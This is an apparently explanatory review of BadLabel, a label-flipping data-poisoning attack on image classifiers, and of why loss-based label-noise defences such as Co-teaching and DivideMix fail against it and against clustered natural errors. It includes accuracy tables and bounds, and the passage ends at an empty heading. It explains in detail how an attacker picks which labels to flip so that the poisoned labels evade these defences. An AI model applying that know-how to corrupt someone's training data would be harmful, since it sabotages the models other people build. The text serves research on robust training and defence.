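Before the softmax, the typical and misclassified pictures tie because each has a class with a probability of 0.005, even though flipping the misclassified one would gain little, since its correct label already has a loss of 4.6. After the softmax, the lowest score also depends on the scores of the other classes, and the three pictures rank in the same order as their gains.

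If the attacker applies softmax after every epoch, the influence of earlier epochs also fades. Without normalisation, the score of a false class would be αT times its average log probability, so every epoch would count equally, as it does in the objective. Suppose two examples have different scores at some point and identical probabilities from then on. Each application of softmax at least halves the distance between their scores, so less than a thousandth of it is left after ten epochs. With 120 epochs, the choice of flips would then depend mostly on the last few models. By that stage the network has fitted nearly all the correct labels, so cases like the misclassified picture are rare in the training set.

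The rule produces different errors from asymmetric or instance-dependent noise. BadLabel would keep the label on a blurred photograph of a deer that might be a horse, and relabel a clear photograph of a deer as, for example, a truck.

### How flips with a high loss end up with a low one

BadLabel picks the labels with the highest loss, yet it can defeat defences that discard high-loss labels because the attacker and the defender compute loss with different models. The attacker maximises loss under models trained on the correct labels, while the defender uses a model that is training on the flipped labels and has had the chance to learn them.

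In the typical picture, the flipped label has a probability of 0.005 and a loss of 5.3 under the attacker's network. If the victim model has learned to give that label a probability of 0.8, its loss there is 0.22, well within the range of a correct label. The losses differ because the two models have learned different versions of what the classes look like.

Large networks can eventually fit even random labels, so wrong labels can also have low losses by the end of training. A defence that makes the small-loss assumption only needs them to have high losses early on. To defeat it, the flipped labels must be easy enough to learn that their losses are low early in training. Zhang and colleagues attribute the ease of learning BadLabel's flips to their position, far from the class boundaries and in clusters.

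The clusters form without any step that builds them, because the network gives similar pictures similar probabilities. If one clear photograph of a ship on open water has "frog" as its least plausible class, similar photographs probably do too, and they will have similar places in the ranking. The attacker therefore tends to relabel them together and give them the same false label. The victim then has a large group of similar pictures that share one label, which is the kind of pattern that networks learn first.

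Suppose that 100 similar pictures of ships share a visual feature, and that 70 of their labels are false. If the errors are symmetric, the false labels spread over nine classes, with about eight in each, so the 30 correct labels still form the largest group and the network still associates the feature with ships. If all 70 false labels are "frog", then 70 examples push the network to associate the feature with frogs and only 30 with ships. The two-class analysis in *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* relied on the same kind of majority, but it assumed that errors occur at random, so that correct labels outnumber wrong ones for every shared pattern. BadLabel can break this assumption locally even when most labels in the dataset are correct. With ρ = 0.4, for example, it can flip nearly all the labels in a group of typical pictures and none in a group of unusual ones.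 False labels concentrated in this way would also win a vote among nearest neighbours, provided that the defender's distance measure places the mislabelled pictures close together.

The correct labels that remain also help the attacker. Because he flips the labels of the pictures that a network recognises most easily, the remaining correct labels belong disproportionately to difficult pictures. Pan and colleagues found that difficult pictures with correct labels can have losses as high as those of mislabelled pictures. It follows from the selection rule that BadLabel brings the losses of correctly labelled and mislabelled pictures closer together from both sides, by putting false labels on easy pictures and leaving correct labels on hard ones. The relative size of the two effects is an open question.

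### Flipped labels learned before correct ones

Networks usually fit correct labels before wrong ones, but Zhang and colleagues found the reverse early in training on the poisoned data. At epoch 5, the flipped labels had lower losses than the correct ones. By epoch 10, the two sets of losses were nearly indistinguishable.

At epoch 5, the losses still help distinguish false labels from true ones, but the false labels tend to have lower losses, so a defender who trusts low losses will tend to mistake them for true labels. At epoch 10, the losses barely distinguish the two.

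Co-teaching would encounter both situations. If the defender sets the final share to discard at 40%, the schedule discards 20% of each batch in the fifth epoch. In the extreme case where every flipped label has a lower loss than every correct one, a batch of 100 examples with 40 flipped labels would lose 20 correct labels and no flipped ones, so half of the remaining labels would be false. By the tenth epoch, the method discards 40 examples from each batch. If losses no longer differ between the two groups, it removes flipped and correct labels in proportion, and 40% of the remaining labels are still flipped.

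The timing is especially bad for DivideMix. It warms up for ten epochs on CIFAR-10, so it first uses its two bell curves to separate the labels at about the point where Zhang and colleagues found the losses hardest to tell apart. A shorter warm-up might not help, because bell curves fitted around epoch 5 could put the flipped labels in the low-loss group.

These observations support the view that BadLabel reverses early learning, but they do not isolate the cause. The attacker's rule changes the clusters, the uniform false labels within them and the difficulty of the remaining correct examples all at once. One test would be to mislabel the same pictures but scatter their false labels over several classes. If the reversal disappeared, consistent labels would be the main cause. DivideMix provides some evidence for this even without an attacker, since Li and colleagues saw their network learn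 a regular confusion between similar classes within ten epochs.

### Which model the published losses come from

The abstract of Zhang and colleagues' journal version says that BadLabel flips labels so that the losses of clean and noisy labels become indistinguishable. This matches the measurements at epoch 10, but it is misleading as a description of the method, because the objective has no term that makes the two sets of losses match. An attacker who wanted matching losses would have to predict the victim's model and limit the loss under it, as Koh and colleagues did with their decoy. BadLabel only makes the flips as implausible as possible to a network that has learned the correct labels. The losses become similar because of what the victim then learns from the flips, and they are not guaranteed to match for another dataset, defence or epoch.

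The opening figure of *BadLabel* shows overlapping losses for flipped and correct labels. According to an appendix, these losses come from DivideMix at epoch 10, when the model had been training on data with 40% of the labels flipped. The figure's caption describes the model as properly trained, which a reader could take to mean trained on correct labels.

BadLabel's objective selects the labels with the highest loss under networks trained on correct labels, so such a network should still give these flips a high loss. In the example above, the flipped label of the typical picture has a loss of 5.3 under the attacker's network, compared with 0.9 or 3.0 for a random false label on the ambiguous picture. By this measure, BadLabel's flips should stand out more clearly than random errors.

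The inference depends on a second clean-trained network assigning low probability to the same classes as the attacker's network. This is likely for typical pictures, since Arpit and colleagues found that some real examples are easy for a network from almost any starting point. It is less likely for unusual pictures that the attacker's network recognised only because it had memorised their labels, since a network trained on different examples might not make confident predictions about them.

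A person looking through the dataset would probably also notice many of the flips, because the attack puts the least fitting labels on the clearest pictures. It is hard for the defender to get a judgement from a person or model that has not already learned from the flipped labels. Co-teaching and DivideMix judge labels with networks that train on the poisoned data from the first epoch.

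## What BadLabel did to eleven label-noise algorithms

Zhang and colleagues measured how much BadLabel reduces accuracy by training eleven label-noise learning algorithms on data poisoned with it. They also trained a network in the ordinary way, with no defence. Nearly all the algorithms did at least slightly better than the undefended network when 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels were flipped, but nearly all did worse when 60% were flipped.

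### The tests

The main tests used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with a PreAct-ResNet18 as the victim model. Other tests checked the results on MNIST and on a DenseNet. The attacker flipped 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the training labels and left the test labels correct. Each BadLabel test on the two CIFAR datasets used five random seeds. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation for a given method was usually below two percentage points, so chance does not explain gaps of 20 points or more. The same algorithms also ran on symmetric and instance-dependent noise and, for CIFAR-10, on asymmetric noise.

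For each method, *BadLabel* reports the highest test accuracy in any epoch ("best") and the average over the final ten epochs ("last"). The best figure overstates how well every method would do in practice, because finding that epoch takes correctly labelled test data. A defender who set aside part of a poisoned dataset to decide when to stop training would be scoring the model against flipped labels, and would tend to pick an epoch in which the model had learned them. The difference between the two figures can be large. With 60% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, the undefended network's best accuracy is 69.79% and its last is 41.43%. Even when accuracy only fluctuates from epoch to epoch, the maximum is higher than the model's typical accuracy.

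The table gives best accuracies on CIFAR-10, in per cent. In each cell, the first number is for symmetric noise and the second is for BadLabel.

| Training method | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 85.21 / 76.76 | 79.90 / 58.79 | 69.79 / 39.64 | 43.00 / 17.80 |
| Co-teaching | 89.19 / 80.41 | 84.80 / 56.81 | 58.25 / 14.42 | 21.76 / 10.51 |
| DivideMix | 96.21 / 84.81 | 95.08 / 58.44 | 94.80 / 28.38 | 81.95 / 6.87 |
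| ProMix | 97.40 / 94.95 | 96.98 / 48.36 | 90.80 / 24.87 | 61.15 / 9.51 |
| SOP | 96.17 / 84.96 | 95.64 / 66.25 | 94.83 / 42.59 | 89.94 / 12.70 |

ProMix is a later selection method designed to keep as many correctly labelled examples as possible. SOP gives each training example extra adjustable numbers meant to absorb the error in its label, so that the network's weights don't fit that error.

The noise rate alone does not explain the damage. DivideMix's accuracy fell only from 96.21% to 94.80% when symmetric noise rose from 20% to 60%. At the same 60% rate, it was 81.59% with instance-dependent noise and 28.38% with BadLabel. Human labelling errors also did less damage to ProMix than BadLabel did. *ProMix* (2022) reports an accuracy of 96.34% on the version of CIFAR-10 in which paid workers got about 40% of the labels wrong. When BadLabel flipped 40% of the labels, the same method reached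 48.36% in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

### The missing peak

BadLabel's effect is clearest in the undefended network, where, compared with symmetric noise, it lowers peak accuracy much more than final accuracy. With 60% of the labels wrong, accuracy peaks at 69.79% under symmetric noise and 39.64% under BadLabel, a difference of about thirty points. At the end of training, it is 41.43% under symmetric noise and 35.66% under BadLabel, a difference of about six points.

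Under symmetric noise, the network first learns mostly from the correct labels, then loses 28 points of accuracy as it memorises the wrong ones. Under BadLabel it loses only four points after its peak, most likely because it never reaches a stage where it has learned mainly the correct labels. This fits the finding that flipped labels had the lower losses at epoch 5. At a noise rate of 40%, accuracy falls by 15 points under symmetric noise and three under BadLabel.

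Many label-noise algorithms exploit or prolong that early stage. This explains how an attack can take 66 points off DivideMix while doing only moderate extra harm to an undefended network trained to the end. Most of what DivideMix loses is the advantage it had gained from early learning.

### How selection goes wrong

Co-teaching keeps the examples with the lowest losses and discards the rest. Suppose that the trainer sets the final share to discard equal to the noise rate ρ, as Han and colleagues did, and that every flipped label has a lower loss than every correct one. Each network then keeps a share 1 − ρ of the batch, and the fraction of flipped labels in its selection is

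min(ρ / (1 − ρ), 1).

This fraction is 1/4 at a noise rate ρ of 20%, 2/3 at 40%, and 1 at 60%. If the losses carried no information, it would be ρ. The losses at epoch 10 were close to this milder case, but they come from a single point in training, and each round of selection changes the losses used in the next.

Suppose a batch contains ten similar photographs of ships on open water, seven labelled "frog" and three labelled "ship". The first network has learned the pattern and gives "frog" a probability of 0.7 and "ship" 0.3 on all ten. The flipped labels then have a loss of 0.36 and the correct ones a loss of 1.20. If the cut-off lies between these values, the second network trains on only the seven flipped labels in that step, which all push it towards "frog". By the next pass it may give "frog" a probability of 0.9, so the two losses become 0.11 and 2.3. When it then selects examples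 for the first network, it is even more certain to leave out the correct labels. After a few exchanges, neither network learns from a correctly labelled ship of this kind.

Using two networks does not help here, because both are trained on the same seven frog labels on similar pictures and so select the same examples.

Co-teaching's results roughly fit this account. Its accuracy under BadLabel drops from 56.81% at 40% noise to 14.42% at 60%, while the formula's worst case rises from two thirds of the kept examples being flipped to all of them. But some of the drop has a simpler cause, because discarding that much of each batch already hurt accuracy when the errors were random. With 60% symmetric noise, Co-teaching reached 58.25%, compared with 69.79% for undefended training.

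*Understanding Clipping In Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026) found a similar turning point in a different setting. It studies a training method that estimates the direction of each update from loss values alone, and examines clipping, which caps large updates and so weakens the influence of examples the model fits badly. With random wrong labels, clipping improved accuracy until half the labels were wrong. Beyond that point, the clipped examples included the correctly labelled ones, and the benefit disappeared. Because BadLabel concentrates its flips, it could push a group of similar pictures past that point at a lower overall noise rate.

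DivideMix can spread the error in more ways. It first divides the data when the losses of flipped and correct labels overlap heavily, so the version it passes from one network to the other keeps many flipped labels and deletes the correct labels of many difficult pictures.

DivideMix replaces the deleted labels with the two networks' average prediction. Suppose that average is 0.7 for "frog" and 0.3 for "ship" on a picture that arrived with the correct label "ship". The sharpening step squares the two numbers and rescales them to add up to 1, which gives about 0.84 and 0.16. The attacker left this picture's label alone, but the algorithm has in effect flipped it to "frog". Training on this target raises the probability of "frog" again, which further increases the loss on correct "ship" labels in the next epoch. Researchers call this self-reinforcing error "confirmation bias".

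The same cycle that makes selections worse when they start out mostly false makes DivideMix so good with random errors, because a mostly correct selection improves the next one. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues found that one network's losses separated correct labels from wrong ones better as training went on, even at high noise rates. After 200 epochs with 80% label noise, the network's internal representations of the training pictures formed ten clusters that matched the true classes, although most of the assigned labels were wrong.

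The gap between DivideMix's best and last accuracy is consistent with a decline of this kind. With 60% BadLabel noise, its accuracy falls from 28.38% to 16.21% by the end of training, three times the drop for the undefended network. Accuracy alone cannot prove the mechanism, which would require counting the flipped labels in the labelled set at each epoch.

### Why methods that do not select by loss also failed

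Several of the eleven algorithms keep every example and are designed to reduce the harm from training on wrong labels. They rely on other assumptions, most of which BadLabel also violates.

T-Revision uses a transition matrix, a table of the probabilities that a member of one class carries the label of another. The table applies the same probabilities to every member of a class, so it cannot represent an attack that always mislabels the clear ships and never mislabels the others. Suppose the attacker relabels the 40 clearest of every 100 ships as frogs, and the trainer knows that ships are labelled "frog" with a probability of 0.4 and frogs keep their own label with a probability of 0.6. When a clear ship is labelled "frog", the table gives that label a probability of 0.4 if the model answers "ship" and 0.6 if it answers "frog". Training therefore pushes the model towards "frog", even though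 the table's averages are exact.

In practice the trainer has to estimate the table, and the usual methods rely on the pictures the model classifies most confidently. BadLabel relabels such pictures first. T-Revision reached 57.21% accuracy at 40% BadLabel noise and 36.01% at 60%, slightly below undefended training in both cases.

Other methods change the loss function. Many of these robust losses limit the influence of labels to which the model gives low probability, which helps little once the model gives the flipped labels high probability. Peer Loss instead subtracts the loss on a random pairing of one example's picture with another example's label, which removes any benefit from guessing common labels regardless of the picture. But BadLabel's false labels depend closely on the picture, so learning them still lowers the loss. On CIFAR-10 at a noise rate of just 20%, Peer Loss was the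 only algorithm to do worse than undefended training, by about 1.5 points.

Regularisation, which biases training towards some kinds of solution, did somewhat better. ELR (early-learning regularisation) trains the network to stay close to its own earlier predictions, on the assumption that these reflect the correct labels. It reached 85.73% at 20% BadLabel, nine points more than undefended training, but only 35.24% at 60%, about four points less than undefended training. If the early predictions already include the attacker's labels, ELR preserves those too.

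SOP is based on the assumption that wrong labels are scattered exceptions, which its extra parameters can fit before the network's weights do. A large group of similar pictures with the same false label violates this assumption, because one change in the weights fits the whole group. Even so, SOP had the highest accuracy of the eleven algorithms on CIFAR-10 at both 40% and 60% BadLabel noise.

*Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* (2024) provides some independent evidence that clustered errors are a problem even when no attacker has chosen them to do damage. It imitates human mistakes by generating wrong labels that depend on groups of similar features. Existing label-noise algorithms performed worse on these clustered errors.

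### When a defence is worse than none

With 60% BadLabel noise on CIFAR-10, undefended training reaches a best accuracy of 39.64%. SOP, at 42.59%, is the only one of the eleven algorithms to exceed that. DivideMix reaches 28.38% and Co-teaching 14.42%. At the end of training, SOP and RoG are less than one point ahead of the undefended network, and the other nine algorithms are behind it.

An undefended network at least learns from every correct label in the dataset. At this noise rate, only 40% of the labels are correct, and most of them belong to the more difficult pictures. A defence that discards or overwrites these labels therefore removes information that the rest of the dataset cannot replace.

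How the algorithms compared with undefended training depended on the dataset. On MNIST with 40% BadLabel noise, undefended training reached a best accuracy of 74.37%, and all eight algorithms with a reported best accuracy did worse. On CIFAR-100 with 60% BadLabel noise, DivideMix had a slightly higher best accuracy than undefended training (19.17% against 17.70%) but a lower final accuracy (13.04% against 17.05%).

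Undefended training is still not a sensible default. With 60% of CIFAR-10 labels wrong, DivideMix raises best accuracy by 25 points over undefended training if the errors are symmetric, but lowers it by 11 if they come from BadLabel. At 20%, a more plausible rate for an attack, DivideMix raises best accuracy by 11 points with symmetric errors and by 8 with BadLabel. The trainer can't tell which kind of error is present from either the loss or the accuracy on the poisoned labels.

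At 80% BadLabel, DivideMix's best accuracy is 6.87%. CIFAR-10's test set has the same number of pictures in each of its ten classes, so a classifier that ignored the pictures would get about 10% right. With 10,000 test pictures, the standard error of a random guesser's score is only 0.3 points, so 6.87% is far too low to be bad luck. The model must have learned something about the pictures to avoid the right answer so often. For example, it can still tell many ships from other things, but it has learned to give them the wrong label.

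A model that fails this way has still learned something, and a person with some trusted labels might be able to undo part of the damage. If the model called nearly all ships "frog" and rarely called anything else "frog", renaming that class "ship" would correct those predictions. Renaming would not fix everything, because BadLabel picks the least plausible class for each picture separately, so pictures of the same class can get different false labels. If the false name had become the most common label for a class, no algorithm could do this renaming from the poisoned labels alone.

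A score close to 10%, such as Co-teaching's 10.51%, is harder to interpret because the model might have learned nothing useful, or it might have learned some classes correctly and reversed others.

### Two exceptions

ProMix almost withstood the attack at 20% noise on CIFAR-10, with 94.95% accuracy under BadLabel and 97.40% under symmetric noise. No other algorithm reached 86% at that rate of BadLabel. ProMix also did well on MNIST, where it scored 99.66% and the undefended network scored 87.75%. On CIFAR-100, however, its accuracy dropped from 79.99% under symmetric noise to 69.80% under BadLabel.

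On CIFAR-10, ProMix had the best accuracy of the eleven algorithms at 20% BadLabel noise but the worst, 48.36%, at 40%. A method that selects labels aggressively and then trains on its own selection could well behave like this. If most of the labels it starts from are correct, it cleans up the rest very effectively, but if too many are false, it amplifies the attack. Zhang and colleagues' accuracy figures are not enough to confirm this explanation or to locate the change between 20% and 40%. ProMix had no similar drop under instance-dependent noise, still reaching 91.32% at 40%.

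RoG, short for robust generative classifier, is the other exception. On CIFAR-100 it scored higher with 20% BadLabel than with 20% symmetric noise, 70.55% against 66.68%. At 40% BadLabel it scored 58.61%, twelve points above the next best algorithm and two points below its own score under symmetric noise. These figures understate RoG's lead, because they come from the end of training and the other algorithms' figures come from their best epochs.

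RoG works on a trained network. It uses the network's internal representations of the training pictures to describe each class as a bell-shaped cloud of points, fitted to the most compact part of the class so that outliers have little effect. It assigns each new picture to the class whose cloud fits it best, and does not use the loss to judge labels. BadLabel's flips may be easier for RoG to handle for the same reason that they defeat loss-based defences. A group of ships labelled "frog" could form a clump well away from the real frogs, and the fit would leave that clump out as long as the real frogs were in the majority. Random errors are more spread out and may blur the cloud.

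This explanation is a conjecture, but the results at higher noise rates are compatible with it. At 60% BadLabel, when false labels outnumber correct ones, RoG's accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell to 25.74%, compared with 53.08% under symmetric noise. On CIFAR-10, RoG was less accurate under BadLabel than under symmetric noise even at 20% (85.88% against 87.48%), though it was still well ahead of undefended training.

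### How far the results extend

All three datasets consist of small images in balanced classes. Text, medical records or audio may not form the large groups of similar, easily recognised examples that the attack seems to depend on. Even among these datasets, the attack's advantage over unplanned errors varies widely. With 60% of the labels wrong, DivideMix's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 81.59% under instance-dependent noise and 28.38% under BadLabel, while on MNIST it was 54.11% and 44.77%.

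The flip rates are also very high. The lowest is 20%, while Koh and colleagues added poisoned points equal to 3% of the clean data, and El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi measured harm from altering 5% of labels. The worst failures occur at 60% and 80%, where the attacker must control most of the labels. Anyone with a small trusted test set would also easily notice such an attack, since a CIFAR-10 model with 28% accuracy gets most of a few dozen pictures wrong. The results at 20% and 40% matter more in practice, and they are mixed.

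The newest of the eleven algorithms, such as ProMix and SOP, date from 2022. Zhang and colleagues later built Robust DivideMix, a version of DivideMix designed with BadLabel in mind. There seem to be no published BadLabel results for label-noise methods from 2025 and 2026. Some recent papers still test mainly on older kinds of noise. *HamBR* (2026), which aims to restore blurred class boundaries, uses synthetic symmetric noise of up to 90% and asymmetric noise of 40%. At 90% symmetric noise it reached 62.3%, compared with 41.8% and 37.3% for two earlier methods. This is a real improvement, but DivideMix also had excellent scores under symmetric noise. *Is the Information Bottleneck Robust Enough?* (2025) runs its image tests on symmetric noise, asymmetric noise and datasets with real labelling mistakes. It also tests adversarial perturbations, which alter the images rather than the labels.

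The name "BadLabel" can mislead readers looking for later tests of the attack. *Mitigating Label Noise using Prompt-Based Hyperbolic Meta-Learning in Open-Set Domain Generalization* (2024) lists it among the defences, with 47.61% accuracy on the PACS dataset with 20% symmetric noise. That entry presumably refers to Robust DivideMix, and it doesn't show how the attack affects other methods.

The closest recent work is *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination* (2026). Its defence trains several small models on the poisoned data and decides which examples to keep or visit more often by how much the models disagree in ranking them. The attacker may change any set of labels smaller than half the dataset, and for some attacks he first trains a model on clean data, as BadLabel's attacker does. One of these attacks flips the labels of the examples that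 this model classifies least stably, to try to evade the ranking. BadLabel does nearly the opposite, preferring examples that the attacker's model classifies confidently, so success against this attack would not show that the defence works against BadLabel. The paper also does not test an attacker who optimises his flips against the way the defender's small models train.

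## Wrong labels with low loss when nobody is attacking

Loss-based defences can fail without an attacker. BadLabel seems to work because its false labels are consistent across similar pictures, and ordinary faults in data collection can produce the same consistency. For example, a badly focused camera may make many different animals look like frogs. A shortage of examples can also cause a loss-based filter to make mistakes, because a model gives low probability to labels that are rare in its training data.

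### Labels taken from damaged pictures

Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, created wrong labels by damaging the inputs. They did this for CIFAR-10 as follows.

1. They applied one kind of damage, such as blur, fog or low contrast, to every picture at a chosen severity.
2. Four image classifiers of different designs each predicted the class of the damaged picture.
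3. For each picture, they chose one of the four classifiers at random and used its prediction as the training label.

Fifteen kinds of damage at three severities gave 45 datasets, with noise rates from 8.3% to 75.0%. Islam and colleagues trained some models on the original pictures with these labels and others on the damaged pictures with the same labels. They compared the results with those from an older benchmark, whose wrong labels come from imperfect classifiers applied to undamaged pictures.

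The table gives percentage accuracy on undamaged test pictures after training on the original pictures. Plain training means training with no defence.

| Source of the wrong labels | Noise rate | Plain training | Co-teaching | DivideMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild frost | 10.1% | 85.0 | 86.8 | 71.9 |
| Moderate snow | 19.4% | 78.9 | 84.3 | 67.6 |
| Imperfect classifiers, no damage | 47.8% | 63.3 | 65.8 | 57.8 |
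| Severe loss of contrast | 47.3% | 59.1 | 42.8 | 45.2 |
| Moderate Gaussian noise | 49.2% | 60.6 | 44.9 | 45.8 |
| Severe pixelation | 58.2% | 46.5 | 27.1 | 37.0 |

Co-teaching beat plain training at the two lower noise rates, and it was still 2.5 points ahead when imperfect classifiers had mislabelled 48% of the pictures. With labels from low-contrast pictures, at almost the same noise rate, it was 16 points behind plain training. Co-teaching discards about the same share of each batch in both cases, so the amount of discarded data cannot explain the difference.

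The evidence about DivideMix is weaker. DivideMix was already 13 points behind ordinary training with mild frost, when only 10% of the labels were wrong, and it was about as far behind with low contrast and Gaussian noise. Since it easily beat ordinary training on random errors in other experiments, something else in this set-up probably hurt its performance.

### Why the two peaks merge

Islam and colleagues argue that image damage makes wrong labels plausible, which merges the low-loss and high-loss peaks that DivideMix relies on. A dog photographed with very little contrast can look like a black cat, so a model fits the label "cat" as easily as it fits correct labels on other pictures.

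This cannot be the whole explanation, because with Gaussian noise Co-teaching did about as badly when it trained on the original pictures, in which the dog still looks like a dog. Its accuracy was 44.9% after training on the original pictures and 44.7% after training on the damaged ones. With low contrast, training on the damaged pictures lowered Co-teaching's accuracy from 42.8% to 22.1%. But plain training also lost eight points, perhaps because the test pictures were undamaged and no longer resembled the training pictures.

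Another likely cause is that many of the wrong labels are for the same class. Gaussian noise raised the share of pictures labelled "frog" by 22 percentage points, and only 24% of the pictures with that label were frogs. If 10% of the pictures were frogs, then 32% had the label "frog" after the noise was added, and about half of the wrong labels in the dataset were "frog". The corresponding class in the older benchmark was "truck", which gained only 8 points.

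A common label has a low loss even before the model has learned anything about the pictures. Suppose a network has learned only how frequent each label is. It gives "frog" a probability of 0.32 on every picture, which is a loss of 1.14, and gives each of the other nine classes about 0.076, a loss of 2.58. A filter that selects low-loss examples would select the frog labels, three quarters of which are wrong, before the correct labels of every other class. Islam and colleagues did not test this mechanism separately, but it would affect both original and damaged pictures.

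Pictures that were ambiguous from the start do not account for the failure. When the researchers kept only the pictures that all four classifiers had recognised before the damage, Co-teaching reached 46.4% with Gaussian noise and plain training reached 58.7%.

It is uncertain how often real datasets contain errors like these. Islam and colleagues compared their labels with a version of CIFAR-10 that records how people disagree about each picture. Labels produced with mild weather effects and mild digital damage were closest to the human pattern, and Co-teaching worked well at such low noise rates. The settings where Co-teaching failed were further from that pattern. However, the people had labelled undamaged pictures, so the comparison is weak evidence of how they would label badly damaged ones.

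### Rare classes discarded as errors

Wrong labels can have low loss even without damage if some classes are much rarer than others. Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, tested ten label-noise methods on seven medical datasets. One, DermaMNIST, has 7,008 training pictures of skin lesions in seven classes of very unequal size. To create wrong labels, they trained a network on clean pictures and replaced about 20% of the training labels with other classes, favouring those to which the network gave higher probabilities.

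Early in training, Co-teaching discarded every correctly labelled example of two of the seven classes, and its final accuracy on both was zero. It kept nearly all the correctly labelled examples of the largest class. Its final overall accuracy was 73.08%, compared with 79.97% for plain training.

The two classes were discarded because their correct labels had higher losses than most of the wrong labels in the dataset. In the largest class, correct labels had much lower losses than wrong labels, as the small-loss assumption requires. Label frequency may again explain the difference. If one class has 60% of the labels and another has 1%, and a network has learned only these frequencies, their labels have losses of 0.51 and 4.6. A defence that removes the 20% of each batch with the highest losses would remove the rare class completely, so the network would never learn it.

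Class imbalance can also concentrate the errors in a small class. Suppose one class has 70 of the 7,008 pictures and another has 4,200. At a noise rate of 20%, 56 pictures in the small class keep their correct label, while 840 in the large class get a wrong one. If a tenth of those 840 are labelled as the small class, its 84 wrong labels outnumber its 56 correct ones.

At 50% label noise, Co-teaching's overall accuracy was ten points higher than plain training's by the end of training, but it was less accurate in most classes. Its advantage came from the largest class. A hospital that checked only overall accuracy would have chosen the model that was worse at recognising most kinds of lesion.

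Wrong labels that depend on the picture are not enough to cause this failure. PathMNIST, a set of tissue pictures, has nine classes of roughly equal size. With 50% of its labels wrong in the same input-dependent way, Co-teaching finished at 86.54% accuracy and plain training at 56.54%. Ma and colleagues then removed pictures until the largest class was a hundred times the size of the smallest. At 20% noise, Co-teaching still led in overall accuracy but fell behind plain training on the rare classes, whereas it had led in every class on the balanced version. This is good evidence that imbalance is a cause, although the smaller dataset also gave every method less to learn from.

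The benchmark also includes errors from medical practice. In DRTiD, a set of eye photographs, community health workers assigned the training labels and experts later established the correct grades of diabetic eye disease. Co-teaching's final accuracy was 38.25%, compared with 46.36% for plain training. Co-teaching failed completely on the last two of the five grades, which are severe and proliferative disease if the classes follow the paper's order. Using different selection thresholds for common and rare classes, together with two other changes to training, raised DivideMix's final accuracy from 41.09% to 50.73%.

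In *When the Small-Loss Trick is Not Enough*, Chelouche, Lachaize and colleagues (2024) also gained nothing from selection by loss when they trained on real sewer inspection reports and tested on labels from experts. Co-teaching scored 55.7% on mean average precision, which measures how well a model ranks the pictures that show each defect, and plain training scored 56.0%. On aerial photographs with 20% of the labels wrong, Co-teaching raised the score from 49.0% to 72.8% when the errors were uniformly random, but only from 40.1% to 41.9% when the errors removed and added equal numbers of labels in each class.

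### Tipping points

*Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (Oyen, Kucer and colleagues, 2022) shows how many wrong labels any method could tolerate in the ideal case, where a classifier knows exactly how often each label occurs for each input and predicts the most frequent one. Such a classifier is right as long as the true label remains the most frequent.

Suppose there are c classes and errors are uniform, so that a noise rate of ρ gives each false label a share of ρ/(c − 1). The true label stays in front while

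1 − ρ > ρ/(c − 1), which means ρ < (c − 1)/c.

When errors are spread evenly over all the other classes, each false label becomes as common as the true one at an error rate of 90% for ten classes and 99.9% for a thousand. If each class's errors are split equally among only s other classes, this threshold falls to s/(s + 1), however many classes there are. It is 67% when s is 2 and 50% when s is 1.

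Oyen and colleagues found a similar drop on CIFAR-10 when all the mislabelled images in a class were given the same wrong label. As the noise rate rose from 40% to 60%, accuracy fell from 58.94% to 35.26% with plain training and from 67.79% to 22.80% with Co-teaching. Co-teaching did better than plain training below the tipping point and worse above it, as one would expect from a method that reinforces whichever label is in the majority.

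Both limits assume that every member of a class is equally likely to have a wrong label. When the errors depend on the input, the same comparison applies separately to each kind of picture, and a low overall noise rate does not protect a group in which most labels are false. Oyen and colleagues worked out that the most harmful errors assign the most plausible wrong class to examples far from any class boundary.

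BadLabel also prefers clear examples but gives them the least plausible label, which requires only slightly more label changes than using a more plausible one. Suppose a certain kind of picture belongs to class 1 with a probability of 0.90, to class 2 with 0.08 and to class 3 with 0.02. To overturn the majority, an attacker must change about 46% of the class 1 labels to class 2, or about 49% to class 3.

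On artificial data with two features, label errors far from the class boundaries substantially reduced a neural network's accuracy at noise rates of only 10% and 20%. The effect was much smaller on CIFAR-10. At 20% noise, plain training reached 76.92% accuracy with these errors and 78.15% with errors that depended only on the class. Oyen and colleagues had to estimate the distance from a boundary for real images using a rough measure of visual similarity, so they may not have found the most harmful errors.

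### A bound for errors that depend on the input

Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, turned the idea of a local majority into a bound on what any training method can achieve. Their central quantity, relative signal strength, measures how much of the evidence for the true class survives in the labels at a given input x. Let η_j be the probability that x truly belongs to class j, and η̃_j the probability that its assigned label is j. Then

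M(x) = the smallest value, over classes j, of (max η̃ − η̃_j) / (max η − η_j),

where max η and max η̃ are the largest of these probabilities, and a ratio of 0/0 counts as infinite.

The numerator is the most probable label's lead over class j, and the denominator is the most probable true class's lead over class j. For example, suppose x certainly belongs to class 2 and the three labels have probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The label "2" then leads by 0.3 over class 1 and by 0.5 over class 3. With perfect labels both leads would be 1, so M(x) is the smaller ratio, 0.3. If a false label is the most probable, M(x) is zero.

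Now suppose that M(x) exceeds some positive value κ for all but a fraction ε of the inputs, and that there are K classes and n training examples. For any training method, there is a problem fitting this description on which its expected error exceeds the lowest possible error by at least

((K − 1)/K)·ε + constant/(κ√n).

More data can make up for the weak evidence that the second term describes, but more data of the same kind cannot reduce the first term, because it does not contain n. With ten classes and 5% of inputs in the weak region, the first term is 4.5 percentage points.

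Zhu and colleagues also proved that simply choosing the classifier that best fits the given labels, and ignoring the errors, keeps the excess error below roughly

ε + (1/κ)√(V/n),

where V measures how flexible the set of available classifiers is. The two bounds have almost the same form, so in the worst case no method can do much better than ignoring the noise. This does not contradict DivideMix's success with random errors. The lower bound concerns the hardest problem of each kind, and the upper bound is of little use for a large network, whose V is so high that it can memorise everything. Zhu and colleagues applied their result by fitting a linear classifier to features from a network that had learned without labels, and report the best results at the time on the versions of CIFAR that contain human errors.

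### A local majority of wrong labels

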